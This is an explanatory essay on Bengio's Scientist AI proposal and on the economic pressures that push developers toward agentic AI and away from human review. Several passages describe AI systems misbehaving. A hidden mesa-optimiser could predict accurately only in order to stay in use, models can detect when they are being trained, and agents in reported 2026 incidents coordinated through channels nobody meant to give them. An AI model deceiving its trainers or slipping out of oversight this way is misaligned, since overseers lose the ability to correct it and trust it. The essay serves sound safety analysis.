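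A user could use one format to ask what people say about the shape of Earth, and the factual format to ask whether Earth is flat. But on many subjects, such as history and psychology, the data consist almost entirely of what people have said, so the network might never learn to use the factual format for them. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the system to estimate the probability that a claim is true whenever it explains why someone made the claim. An estimate improves the training score if it helps to explain the rest of the data, and the system is never told the right answer.

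All of this depends on software that doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for the text-processing step but give no completed algorithm. A working version would have to identify who is speaking, handle irony and quotation, and decide which scientific results count as facts. Mistakes in that last task could do the most damage, because the predictor would treat a false statement as true.

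### One question from start to finish

At the centre of the system is a predictor, *Q*. It takes a statement *y* and a context *x*, and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. Training pushes this estimate toward the Bayesian posterior:

$$Q(y \mid x) \;\approx\; P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

*D*<sub>n</sub> is the dataset of *n* records. *P*<sub>0</sub> is the prior, which assigns probabilities before the system sees any data and favours simple explanations. The posterior is the probability a perfect reasoner would assign after updating that prior on all the records. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it aims to estimate the posterior regardless of what effect its answer will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because its data may be misleading or it may have too little computing power.

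Suppose the question is whether a herbal pill prevents migraines, and the data contain 300 enthusiastic reviews and one clinical trial. The reviews are entered as claims, with their authors and dates, and the trial's measurements as facts. A second network, the Explainer, then suggests statements that might explain the reviews. One must be that the pill works, and another might be that the manufacturer paid for the reviews.

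In an example with invented numbers, the system starts with a 20 percent chance that the pill works and a 50 percent chance that the manufacturer made the payments. If the manufacturer paid, the chance of seeing reviews like these is 90 percent whether or not the pill works. If it did not pay, the chance is 60 percent for a pill that works and 10 percent for a useless one. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of such reviews is 75 percent for a pill that works and 50 percent for a useless one, so the reviews raise the pill's chance of working only from 20 to about 27 percent. The trial's bad result is four times as likely for a useless pill, which lowers the final chance to about 9 percent.

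A model that imitated the reviews would recommend the pill, whereas Scientist AI would return 9 percent and could show a person the statements behind that figure. The real predictor would be a neural network, so it would only approximate this calculation. It could answer directly or average over several sets of statements from the Explainer.

Before the answer goes out, a scaffold of ordinary software checks whether releasing it would be too dangerous. The designers choose a harmful event *H*, and the predictor estimates its probability with and without the answer. The scaffold withholds the answer if

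$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \;\ge\; \alpha, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where α is a threshold that the designers also choose. Suppose *H* is that the user needs hospital treatment, and the answer about the pill raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The left-hand side is then about 0.18, so with α set at 0.5 the user gets the answer. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine might raise the probability from 0.1 to 1 percent. That is an increase of about 2.3, and the scaffold would return "no prediction".

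Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the scaffold selects outputs for their consequences. If the system needs any agency, they want it to be in code that people can read and audit, while the network only estimates probabilities.

### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training rewards a predictor only for the accuracy of its predictions, not for their effects on the world. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. If a released prediction affects the world and someone records the effect, the record can enter only a later dataset, as more data for the predictor to explain. Developers also must not choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after release. This rule is demanding for a company, which could not keep a version because its answers brought in the most customers.

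Bengio and colleagues also express the idea as a symmetry. If possible futures with equal prior probability were swapped and the past left unchanged, consequence-invariant training would treat every predictor the same way as before. The Bayesian posterior already has this symmetry, but an imperfect predictor may not, so they impose the condition on the training process.

In one example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the chance of a rise, within limits of 25 and 75 percent. If the predictor forecasts a 70 percent chance of a rise, the chance becomes 70 percent. A predictor could steer the number toward 10 by forecasting a 75 percent chance of a rise whenever the number is below 10 and a 25 percent chance whenever it is above. All of these forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone does not prevent steering.

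The symmetry does rule out the steering predictor here. Up and down are mirror images around zero, so a symmetrical predictor must give a rise from 5 the same probability as a fall from −5, but the steering predictor gives them 75 and 25 percent. However, a predictor that steered the number toward zero would satisfy the symmetry, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues note that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. They do not analyse this for realistic cases, such as an election or a war, where it is hard to say what the mirror image would be.

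Ordinary pretraining comes close to following the informal rule, since it scores predictions against a fixed body of text. Scientist AI differs in that its network has to estimate what is true as well as what people say, and its developers do not then train it with reinforcement learning on the results of its answers.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Even if training never rewards dangerous behaviour, it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem limits the probability of this. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering any question. It then groups all possible predictors into bands with similar training scores. At every step of training,

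$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> were one in a trillion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> were a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

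The proof takes only a few lines, and the harder part is showing that both quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued more generally that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. The argument for a small *C*<sub>bad</sub> is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points toward dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through an accidental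 correlation.

The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence there is much less reason to expect numbers that small. Neural networks tend to make related errors on related inputs. A single flaw, such as treating a calm tone as a sign of safety, might produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a million in some band had that flaw, *R*<sub>shell</sub> would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this, saying that their estimate of rarity can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which the training score hardly changes.

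The contents of the best-scoring bands are also hard to determine. Late in training, the relevant quantity is the share of dangerous predictors among the extremely rare random networks that predict superbly. Typical random networks provide little evidence about that share, because they almost never predict anything well, even though they also almost never do anything dangerous. Neither *R*<sub>shell</sub> nor *C*<sub>bad</sub> can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that they are rare, but a failed search would not prove it.

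A simpler argument does not require *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be small. With enough computing power, the predictor should come so close to the posterior that the guarded system becomes as safe as one using the posterior itself. Both arguments assume that a perfect predictor would be safe behind the guardrail over a long period. Checking answers one at a time does not ensure this. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, the odds would be about 22,000 times higher. The prior and the dataset must also be neutral, meaning that nobody may choose them to bring about a particular outcome.

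LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. Its theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It doesn't cover harm from deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, agents that developers build around the predictor, interactions between several predictors, or attackers who design their questions to fool the system.

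### Hidden optimisers

A network trained to predict might become a mesa-optimiser, meaning that it pursues an aim of its own, and predict accurately because this serves that aim. For example, accuracy could keep it in use until it can pursue that aim in other ways. As long as it answers correctly, it gets the same training score as an honest predictor.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the network could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way, and that training penalises these errors. The network also has no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder. When it uses the Explainer, its final probability depends on statements people can read, so a false conclusion would need false steps that fit the rest of the data.

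But the penalty for rare errors is weak. A predictor that is wrong on one question in ten million has almost the same average score as one that is always right. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, but no training can cover every situation. A network that could detect when it was being trained might also answer differently afterwards. Researchers at LawZero found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when someone masked parts of their internal activity or added noise to it, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods use this kind of masking, so the researchers discuss whether a model could take it as a sign of training, but they did not show that a model does.

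Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a network to report what it has learned. Bengio said in the talk that his system may withhold knowledge but will not lie when it expresses high confidence. The 2026 paper is more cautious and accepts that a network could hold beliefs that it cannot express in words and that might never appear in its explanations.

### Predictions that change what they predict

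Publishing a forecast can make it come true. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 90 percent chance if they panic, and they will panic if a trusted AI puts the risk above 30 percent. A published forecast of either 5 or 90 percent would then be correct. An AI with no interest in the bank's fate still has to give one of these answers, and its choice may decide whether the bank survives.

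The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or did not affect the world. In this example the answer would be 5 percent, if depositors would otherwise stay calm. This removes the incentive to steer events, but the forecast can be wrong once people read it. If publishing a true estimate of 40 percent would cause a panic, the reported figure would be much too low.

The 2026 paper instead has the predictor estimate the effect of publishing each possible number. A number *q* is self-consistent if

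$$q = Q(y \mid x,\ \text{publish } q)$$

For the bank, both 5 and 90 percent meet this condition. The scaffold chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as picking the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. Sometimes no number is self-consistent. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers elsewhere, while a forecast of clear roads may bring them back. The scaffold can then publish the number that comes closest to being self-consistent.

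This keeps the predictor from having a preference about the bank, but the whole system now chooses which future to bring about. People can inspect the rule it uses, which is an advantage over a preference hidden in a network. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm when a forecast will help one group and hurt another.

### Adding tools and goals

A predictor that could not search a database or run a simulation would be much less useful. In Scientist AI, the scaffold runs these tools, converts any new text into the proper format, and passes the results to the predictor as context. The predictor can learn from old records what a tool is likely to return. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its training must reward more accurate predictions, not effects on the world.

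These restrictions limit how the predictor can be trained to use tools. Training a model on the results of its own actions is a promising way to improve its tool use, but training the predictor this way with feedback from the outside world would break consequence-invariance. A component that learns to seek useful information is also more agentic than one that only estimates probabilities. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of tool-using agents for later work.

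Tallinn's objection to tool AI, that a short program could turn it into an agent, also applies here, and Bengio now treats it as an opportunity. He told 80,000 Hours that a program could use the predictor to find the action most likely to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, then take that action. The predictor and this program, or scaffold, would together form an agent. People could at least read and check its goals, but anyone who controls the scaffold could remove the safety goal.

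A search for the best action may also find the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, a planner that considers 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass, and these may be among the highest-scoring. Bengio compares this to a jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's safeguards. As a partial solution, he proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable its probabilities are, so that the scaffold can reject any plan for which they are unreliable. This works only if the network can detect its own errors, and neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence on unusual inputs. Sarah Ball and co-authors argued in 2025 that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety, and that an AI system's intelligence therefore cannot be separated from its judgment.

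LawZero is now working on agents with the same kind of guarantees as the predictor. It says its current safety case does not by itself cover larger agentic systems.

### Could Scientist AI compete?

Bengio argues that developers could switch without starting over, by keeping their current raw text, network designs and training tools and changing the data format and training objective. Bengio and colleagues add that a predictor close to its target could, in principle, also do ordinary next-word prediction, so the new format need not lose any ability, but they have not tested this. They say the predictor should not start from an existing language model, because it must learn only from converted text. A full-scale version would therefore have to repeat the expensive pretraining companies have already done.

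Scientist AI would still be expensive if it were used only as a guardrail. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hopes that demonstrating the method will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports criticisms that the approach might not work so well in practice and might arrive too late to matter.

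Experiments could answer the first criticism, but LawZero has published little that helps. In late 2026 its research page listed one experimental paper, the study of masking and noise, which does not test Scientist AI. No results from a trained Scientist AI predictor were publicly known. Bengio and colleagues suggest tests that would need fewer resources than building the full system. Researchers could fine-tune an existing language model on the new format and compare its reasoning and safety with an ordinary model's. They could also give the fine-tuned model the same claim in both formats to see whether it distinguishes what is true from what people say.

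### Limiting agency instead of removing it

Other designs allow some agency but divide or restrict it. In their 2024 essay *Decomposing Agency*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas separate agency into goals, the capacity to implement plans, situational awareness and planning, which need not all come from one mind. In a shipping company, for instance, the owners set the goals, a control room tracks the vessels, planners draw up routes and crews sail them. An AI could take over the route planning without knowing why the owners want the cargo moved or controlling any of the ships. Eric Drexler's proposal to provide AI as many separate services relies on a similar division.

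Dividing agency this way shows developers where they can keep people involved. Scientist AI, for example, can know a great deal about the situation and compare plans while people supply the goals and carry out the actions. However, this arrangement lasts only as long as those roles stay separate. If the company later lets software run the control room and steer the ships, it may create an agent without anyone having decided to build one.

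Developers can also shorten the period over which a system plans. Bengio and colleagues list this among the ways to make agents less dangerous, along with limiting their knowledge to one field and restricting the actions open to them. Shorter planning helps because gaining power usually takes work now and brings benefits later. Suppose acquiring extra servers takes a system 10 units of work today and then yields 2 units a day. The servers yield only 6 units over three days, so a system that counts only three days of results has no reason to acquire them. Over 30 days they yield 60. Training that rewards only the results of the next few days therefore removes much of the incentive to gather resources.

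It also removes the incentive for the patience that long projects require. People can get around this by dividing a project into short tasks and judging each one by how much it seems to help the whole. But this rewards the system for whatever looks useful to them in the long run, including steps whose purpose they misunderstand. Short training tasks also don't guarantee short-term goals, because a system may extend the goals it learned to larger settings, as Ngo warned.

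Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 while a researcher at MIRI, limits how hard a system optimises. A quantiliser chooses at random among the higher-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose a system starts with 1,000 plans of the kind that competent people might suggest. One would be a disaster, but it gets the highest score because of a flaw in the scoring. A system that always takes the top plan will choose the disaster. A quantiliser that picks at random from the highest-scoring 10 percent, or 100 plans, has a 1 percent chance of choosing it. Picking from all 1,000 would reduce this to 0.1 percent, but the average plan would be worse.

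Choosing at random from the best fraction *q* of the options makes any given harm at most 1/*q* times as likely as choosing at random from all of them. With *q* at 10 percent, the risk can rise at most tenfold. This limit is useful only if the original list is fairly safe, so the list should contain plans that people might really suggest. The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If each choice carries an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 choices is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. A quantiliser also gives up some quality with every choice, so a rival that always takes the top plan will usually get better results, unless that plan is disastrous.

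## Why might developers prefer agents to tools?

Designs such as Scientist AI and the quantiliser give up some usefulness for safety. Whether anyone adopts them depends partly on how much more developers and their customers would gain from an agent. The argument that they would gain a lot rests on what people want from AI and on how much human supervision slows it down.

### Results instead of advice

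In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents would win customers even if they understood the world no better than tools do, because people mostly want results. Someone searching for an old photograph wants to find it, and doesn't care how well the program scores on an image recognition test. An investor would rather have profits than excellent advice about which shares to buy, and a traveller who asks for directions wants to reach the destination. A tool leaves the customer to do the rest of the work, so Gwern expects people to choose agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

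The company that runs a system is sometimes also the customer for it, so it can switch to an agent without users asking for one. Gwern mentions, for example, that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning.

The argument for agents works best when people don't care how a result is produced and can easily tell whether they got it. It is weaker for a patient deciding whether to have an operation, who may want good advice but still want to make the decision. A student who pays for help with algebra gains little from a system that does it for them. Demand for advice will therefore survive, but a lot of office work consists of tasks people would happily hand over.

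### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's other economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If that part originally takes a share *p* of the total time, and it becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose an AI system takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes another hour to review it, so *p* is 0.5. Doubling the AI's speed makes the whole process only 1.33 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the output, because the review would still take an hour.

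| Speed of the AI | Time per decision with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 66 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 60.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 101 times |

The last column shows why the pressure to remove people grows as AI improves. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where software buys and sells in fractions of a second. If a human accounts for half of the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the firm's trading speed, which would put it at a severe disadvantage. Profitable firms therefore keep few people in the process, and when something goes wrong, those people may struggle to find the problem before losses mount.

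Human review could also come to make up most of a task's cost as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent gains in efficiency continue. Suppose a task now requires $10 of computing and $10 of human review. After three years, the computing would cost about 16 cents, and review would account for 98 percent of the total. Any large savings would then have to come from reducing human review, unless the company had switched to a larger, more expensive model.

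Amdahl's law limits how quickly one piece of work can be finished. A firm that wants to finish more pieces per day can also hire more reviewers or have them check only a random sample. If review takes 10 percent of the time, removing it raises output by just 11 percent. The case for removing people is therefore much stronger in trading than in a drug trial that lasts for months.

Human review also has to improve the results to be worth keeping. Gwern describes how the human role changed in advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the moves to the program and chose among its suggestions. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Reviewers can also lose skills they rarely use,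 as drivers may when they always follow satellite navigation.

Chess is an unusually clear case, however. Every game has a definite result, so players could tell when human choices began to lose them points. A hospital would find this much harder to judge, so it might keep people involved in decisions long after they had stopped helping, or remove them while they were still preventing serious mistakes.

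### Usefulness, technique and accident

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith offers three reasons to expect developers to build systems that plan, meaning systems that use a model of the world to choose and carry out actions toward an objective. He puts the most weight on usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all require predicting which actions lead to which results and choosing accordingly, often in new situations with little room for trial and error. If a system can't do this, people have to do it themselves. Carlsmith says he would be substantially comforted if planning systems turned out to have no special advantage at the tasks people care about.

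The available techniques could also lead developers to build agents, even if nobody particularly wants agents. Carlsmith compares this to making tables. If the cheapest wood is flammable, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, the cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to train one general planner and adapt it, because there is too little data to train a separate system for each job.

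In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo expects that if several training methods could produce AGI, economic pressure will push researchers toward those that produce the most agentic systems. The broader a system's task, the more it helps if the system can find ways of achieving its goal that nobody trained it to use. A system that aims to help its users understand the world might be much more useful than one that is only good at answering their questions. Ngo also expects researchers to try to give systems longer-term goals, because jobs such as running a company require considering results years or decades away.

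His prediction assumes that agents will not cause serious trouble until they are close to AGI. That assumption is now doubtful. Genewein and colleagues point to incidents in 2026 in which groups of agents, unable to reach their goals by the usual methods, began to coordinate on alternatives, sometimes through channels nobody had meant to give them. Such incidents will weaken the pressure to build agents only if the affected developers and customers lose more from the incidents than they gain from agents.

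Carlsmith's remaining reason is that planning may be a by-product of sophistication. A system trained intensively to predict text might start to plan internally without anyone intending it, or several systems might interact in ways that amount to planning. This implicit agency would make agents harder to avoid, but it doesn't give developers a reason to prefer them.

A developer who refuses to supply planning will lose business if customers need it. But if planning is only a side effect of the cheapest method, a better method could remove the pressure to build agents without disappointing customers. Scientist AI is an attempt at such a method.

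### Who applies the pressure

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) contrasts a tool that carries out an instruction, such as "send this email", with an agent that pursues an outcome, such as increasing customer satisfaction. Grey and Segerie argue that economic incentives strongly favour the agent, and call these incentives "inexorable". That word is too strong for individual customers, who can go back to a tool if an agent loses them money.

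Competition gives firms less choice. The managers of a trading firm may want to approve every trade, but they can't if rival software acts in microseconds. All the firms might be content with human review if everyone kept it, but a firm that kept it alone would lose out to its rivals. Gwern adds that people's preferences differ, so some will choose agents whatever the rest decide.

Military rivals have further reasons to prefer autonomy. Grey and Segerie list speed, cost and resistance to jamming. A drone that steers itself can continue when an enemy jams the radio link that a remote-controlled drone needs. They also describe simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, a US military research agency, in which an AI system consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot with manoeuvres too fast and precise for a human. Staffing can be a bottleneck too. Gwern reports that the US Air Force found it extremely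 difficult to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones.

Genewein and colleagues connect this to the political scientist Allan Dafoe's theory that, over time, rivalry between states favours technologies that increase wealth and power, whether or not they improve people's lives. States that adopt such technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that resist tend to lose influence. The theory explains why an army might accept risks that a shop would not, but it doesn't imply that armies want weapons with purposes of their own. A commander has good reason to want a drone that can finish its mission without a radio link, and just as much reason to want it to return when ordered.

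AI companies also use their own products. If AI speeds up AI research, it helps produce better AI, which can speed up the research again. Genewein and colleagues explain that this feedback loop could, in principle, make progress faster than exponential. The loop slows down whenever a person has to read a result before the next experiment begins. Genewein and colleagues also note that human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, both in training and when people oversee a finished system, which creates pressure for more autonomy.

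This pressure doesn't depend on public demand. A company could sell only tools while using agents in its own research. Removing people would not speed everything up, however. Training runs would still take time, and Genewein and colleagues point out that physical experiments can't go faster than the chemical and biological processes they involve.

Researchers may also find agents more exciting to build than tools. Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) asks whether they will be tempted to give AI systems broad goals. Bayesian Investor leans toward the view that tool-like services will reach human level well before AGIs with broader goals. But whenever he reads LessWrong, he sympathises with the opposite view, that developers will want AGIs with a good deal of agency at around the time those services reach human level. The post tries to clarify one person's intuitions, so it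 is weak evidence about what researchers in general want.

### Possible in theory, under pressure in practice

In a passage headed "Does AGI have to be 'agentic'?", Genewein and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, say that high cognitive ability can in theory be separated from agency. They mention proposals such as oracles and systems that consider only the near future. But they think economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight will remain a significant force toward autonomy, and that the systems with the most impact will probably combine superhuman abilities with full autonomy.

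This is a prediction about which systems will matter most, and powerful non-agents could exist alongside them. People at a leading AI company are well placed to know about the pressures they describe, but the passage gives no estimate of how strong those pressures are or how much worse a non-agent would perform.

Genewein and colleagues write that a large accident, or even a credible near miss, might change public opinion, legal liability and regulation enough to make further steps toward superintelligence commercially unworkable, even if they remained technically possible. They add that economic and military rivalry between states might override these constraints.

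### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people who want more from AI won't need a single agent that can do everything. He describes advanced AI as an expanding range of services, each doing a particular job. Some may be agents, but agency is optional. One service would develop new services, so the system could take on new kinds of work without containing a general agent.

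Drexler's example is translation. A superb translator needs to know a lot about the world, but the job starts with one text and ends with another. The translation would not improve if the system also had preferences about what happened next month. Drexler thinks that essentially all practical tasks are naturally limited in scope and duration in this way. If he is right, customers could get the results Gwern describes from systems that start when someone gives them a task and stop when it is done.

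Carlsmith accepts part of this. Many tasks do not seem to need planning, and specialised systems may need less of it. He also thinks people have often been wrong to predict that machines will need the abilities humans use for the same task. For example, one might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of what was going on around them, but the ones he discusses had little.

But bounded services can together form an agent. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its long-term strategy. One system predicts how a plan will affect earnings, and another generates plans that the first will rate highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. No single system has the goal of maximising the company's earnings, but the combination is designed to plan toward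 it.

A LessWrong summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* makes the opposite point, that a group of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. Game theory has many examples of groups whose members each act sensibly but together produce a result none of them wants. The two points are compatible, because services that may have no common aim when many companies sell them separately may have a very clear one inside a single company.

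Dividing the work among separate systems lets people do some of it, as in the shipping company that Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe. People could replace the system that judges whether plans are ethical, but Carlsmith expects the pressure for complete automation to grow as the other systems get faster.

Drexler's argument is also about what most customers need, but a few people might be enough to build a dangerous agent. One critic asked why nobody would assemble an agent from services, or use services to design one, if this offered a chance to gain power before others could prepare. Another observed that an agent that could make money by any available means would be very valuable to its owner, even if services met every need of the productive economy. Drexler accepts much of this. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying his model anticipates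 a world where "dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

In a later review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler judged that his account of AI fitted the era of language models quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not anticipated. Companies sell language models as separate services for bounded tasks such as translating and summarising. But the same model often does all of these jobs, which makes it more general than the word "service" suggests, and a scaffold can turn it into an agent.

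### Grace's weak pseudo-agents

Even if customers want systems that pursue goals, they may not want systems that pursue them relentlessly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a spectrum that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also opens and closes the windows, to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by any effective means, including buying research, influencing culture and building a mining empire. The arguments for catastrophe usually concern systems near the far end, and Grace doubts that economic incentives generally favour such systems.

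Goal-directedness is valuable because it automates strategy. Without it, a person has to work out what the objective requires and ask the system for each piece. Grace thinks a "weak pseudo-agent" could take over much of this work. Such a system makes a result more likely in ordinary circumstances but doesn't search for new ways of achieving it or try to become more consistent. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a vast number of rules for different situations. It would be useful even though nothing in it would lead it to seek control of the street.

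Customers have a reason to avoid extreme goal-directedness because it is dangerous. If a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal to the limit would cause a disaster, a less goal-directed version would probably cause smaller problems first. Grace therefore expects the most profitable level of agency to be one that achieves much of what users want without too many side effects. As minor evidence, she notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways.

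*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* replies that pseudo-agents may be possible, but sound like the first AGIs humans build rather than the superintelligent systems that come later. One reason to take this seriously, given by Ngo, is that being more agentic makes a system better at achieving its goals, so a system that can modify itself has an incentive to become more agentic. Grace's tidying robot would have no such incentive, because none of its rules would lead it to consider improving itself. The reply is stronger for a system that already pursues goals well and whose job includes improving AI, so automating research matters more here than demand for household robots.

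Grace also observes that an incentive can exist without being strong enough to matter. If companies can build good non-agentic systems without much difficulty, ethical and safety concerns may be enough to make them choose those systems over agents. Settling this would require measuring how much usefulness companies lose by making that choice.

### When removing human review pays

Removing a reviewer saves money and time but lets through mistakes that the reviewer would have caught. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one decision, including the delay, and *e* the proportion of decisions the system gets wrong. Let *r* be the share of those mistakes that reviewers catch, and *L* the average loss from a mistake. A company gains by removing review if

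$$c > e \times r \times L$$

Suppose a shop uses AI to decide on refund requests. The system gets 1 percent of decisions wrong, and each mistake costs £100. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes, but each review costs £2. Review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × £100 = £0.80 per request, so the shop saves £1.20 per request by dropping review.

This decision could change if mistakes drive customers away. If half of the customers who suffer a mistake leave, and each would have brought in £400 of profit, the average cost of a mistake rises to £300. Review then prevents losses of £2.40 per request and is worth keeping. But if a better model makes mistakes in only 0.25 percent of cases, review prevents losses of only £0.60 per request, and the shop again gains by dropping it. More reliable systems therefore weaken the case for review, unless people also start to trust them with more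 important decisions.

The expected cost of rare disasters can exceed all these sums. Suppose one request in a million leads the improved system to leak the shop's customer records, causing £10 million of damage, and reviewers would catch 80 percent of these cases too. This makes review worth another £8 per request, or £8.60 in total. If the shop has to pay for all the damage, it should keep the reviewers.

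If the shop pays for only a tenth of the damage and its customers bear the rest, a £2 review is worth only £1.40 per request to the shop. The shop will drop it, even though keeping it would leave the shop and its customers together £6.60 better off per request. Full legal liability would correct this, provided the shop could afford to pay. Grace likewise expects the market to favour more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

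Long tasks make reliability harder to achieve. If a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

The system fails nearly two times out of three, although it looks very reliable on any single step. It would need to get 99.9 percent of steps right to finish about 90 percent of the time, and 99.99 percent to finish 99 percent of the time.

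Regular checks save many steps. Suppose someone inspects the work after every ten steps and has the system redo any faulty group of ten. Each group has about a 90 percent chance of passing, so the system needs about 111 steps to finish the task, on average. If nobody checks until the end and the system has to start again after each failure, it needs about 273. Both figures assume that the inspector catches all mistakes and that the system can undo them, which may be impossible if it has made a payment or deleted a file.

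At 99 percent reliability, customers will often do better buying short tasks with checks between them, much as Drexler suggests. Compounding errors reduce demand for unsupervised agents for now, but they also give developers an incentive to build agents that can recover from setbacks, an ability Soares describes.

### What customers are asking for

Incentives most clearly favour two of Ngo's six components of agency, planning and flexibility, because customers want a system that can divide a task into steps and recover when one fails. They also favour consequentialism within the task, since a system that does not check whether its actions worked is not much use. Demand for scale is small for a refund desk but large for anyone who wants to automate a chief executive's job or a research programme.

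There is much less demand for a system that has a goal nobody gave it or keeps pursuing an old goal after its owner has chosen a new one. A business that uses software to do its accounts for a year wants it to keep working toward accurate accounts throughout, but also wants to be able to correct or replace it during the year. A system could do this work by taking its aims from its current instructions each day, so its owner would have no reason to pay extra for one that held those aims independently of its instructions.

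Military and research users have more reason to accept long periods without supervision, but they too want to set the goals. Economic incentives would therefore lead to AI with goals of its own mainly as a side effect, as in Carlsmith's example of the flammable tables, where the cheapest way to make what people want also produces something they don't want. Training on long tasks could have this effect, because a system that follows its instructions and one that has acquired the goal for itself can get the same score for finished work.

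## Have developers and customers in fact moved to agents?

If the incentives are as strong as Gwern and Ngo expected, developers should by now be building agents, customers should be buying them, and companies should be cutting back on human review. Software is the best place to check, because programmers were among the first to use agents and they leave detailed records of who wrote, approved and released each piece of code.

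### From loops to products

In the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, hobbyists published simple programs, such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, that had a model break a goal into tasks and work through them. The programs attracted a lot of attention. Almost anyone could now turn a language model into an agent, much as Tallinn had warned in 2011, but these agents rarely worked well. They often repeated themselves or lost track of what they were doing.

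Developers then began to train models for this kind of work. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed in 2025. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete, which arrived with GitHub Copilot in 2022, suggests code as a programmer types. Synchronous agents write and edit code alongside the programmer. Asynchronous agents work on a task alone until they finish it. Over about four years, coding products went from something close to Karnofsky's tool to something close to a full agent.

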